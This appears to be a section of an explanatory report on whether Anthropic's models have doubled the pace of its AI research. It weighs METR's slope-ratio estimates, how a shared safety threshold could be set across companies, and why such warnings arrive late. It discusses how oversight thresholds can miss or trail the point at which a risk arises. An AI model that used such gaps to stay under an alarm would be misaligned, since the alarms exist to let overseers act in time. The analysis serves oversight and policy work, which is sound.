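METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

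Much of this disagreement concerns what the policy means by "twice as fast":

* The August statement compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would have without AI. METR's slope ratio compares it with the past. If good ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 of its old pace, then a current pace of 1.6 is twice as fast by the first comparison and only 1.6 times as fast by the second.
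* The policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. METR warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025. If its best sustained pace had been 20% higher than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.
* The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks.
* If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, the total can reach 2 while AI's own contribution is about 1.8.

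No current method can distinguish a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.1. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on the standard of proof. It has if it must act once it can't rule out a doubling. If it must act only when a doubling is nearly certain, it hasn't yet, and it might not know for many months whether a doubling has occurred. The first standard makes more sense because the threshold serves as an early warning.

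#### A common measure for all companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging every company by a shared minimum standard that outsiders can audit. The standard would depend on expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but on the pace of AI progress for automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues make this exception because automated AI research leads to no single kind of harm but could worsen several, including loss of control over AI systems and the concentration of power. They would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then determine whether a new model breaks it. They say that such a standard would cover the existing thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three companies they compare.

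A shared procedure would stop each company from choosing the breakpoint or set of models that gives the most convenient answer. Those choices made the difference between 1.86 and 4.3 for Claude Mythos Preview. The procedure would have to fix these choices, and the curve used to join the benchmarks, before anyone sees the scores. The choice of curve alone can move METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Testing models one at a time is also risky, because the procedure might have raised an alarm at Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the old line, and withdrawn it at Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1 point above.

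#### Why the warning may come late

A slope ratio describes progress that has already happened. Even under good conditions, Ho and colleagues' test needed two to three months to detect a doubling, and in three months at double speed a company makes as much progress as it used to make in six. A model also has to finish training before anyone can score it, and dprkay guesses that improvements in the main stage of training take three to six months to show up. Today's scores therefore partly reflect the help researchers got from an earlier, weaker generation of AI.

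The delay is longer if the acceleration is gradual. Suppose the pace rises steadily from its old level to three times that level over a year. It reaches double the old pace after six months, but by then the company has averaged only 1.5 times the old pace. The average reaches 2 at the end of the year, when the actual pace is 3. Fitting one straight line after the breakpoint gives roughly the average. dprkay suspects that something like this happened at Anthropic, with a ratio of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently.

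Publication adds to the delay. The acceleration in METR's estimate began around October 2025, and the public read about it in November 2026. Anyone who looked only at released models would also have missed the internal models that made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by counting an acceleration that the company expects as well as one it observes. That helps only if someone tracks signs that change before the scores do. In May, METR asked Anthropic to report more of these leading indicators and recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers. Its November assessment drew on internal training measurements and forecasts for a future model, which could give earlier warning than benchmark scores, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other details.
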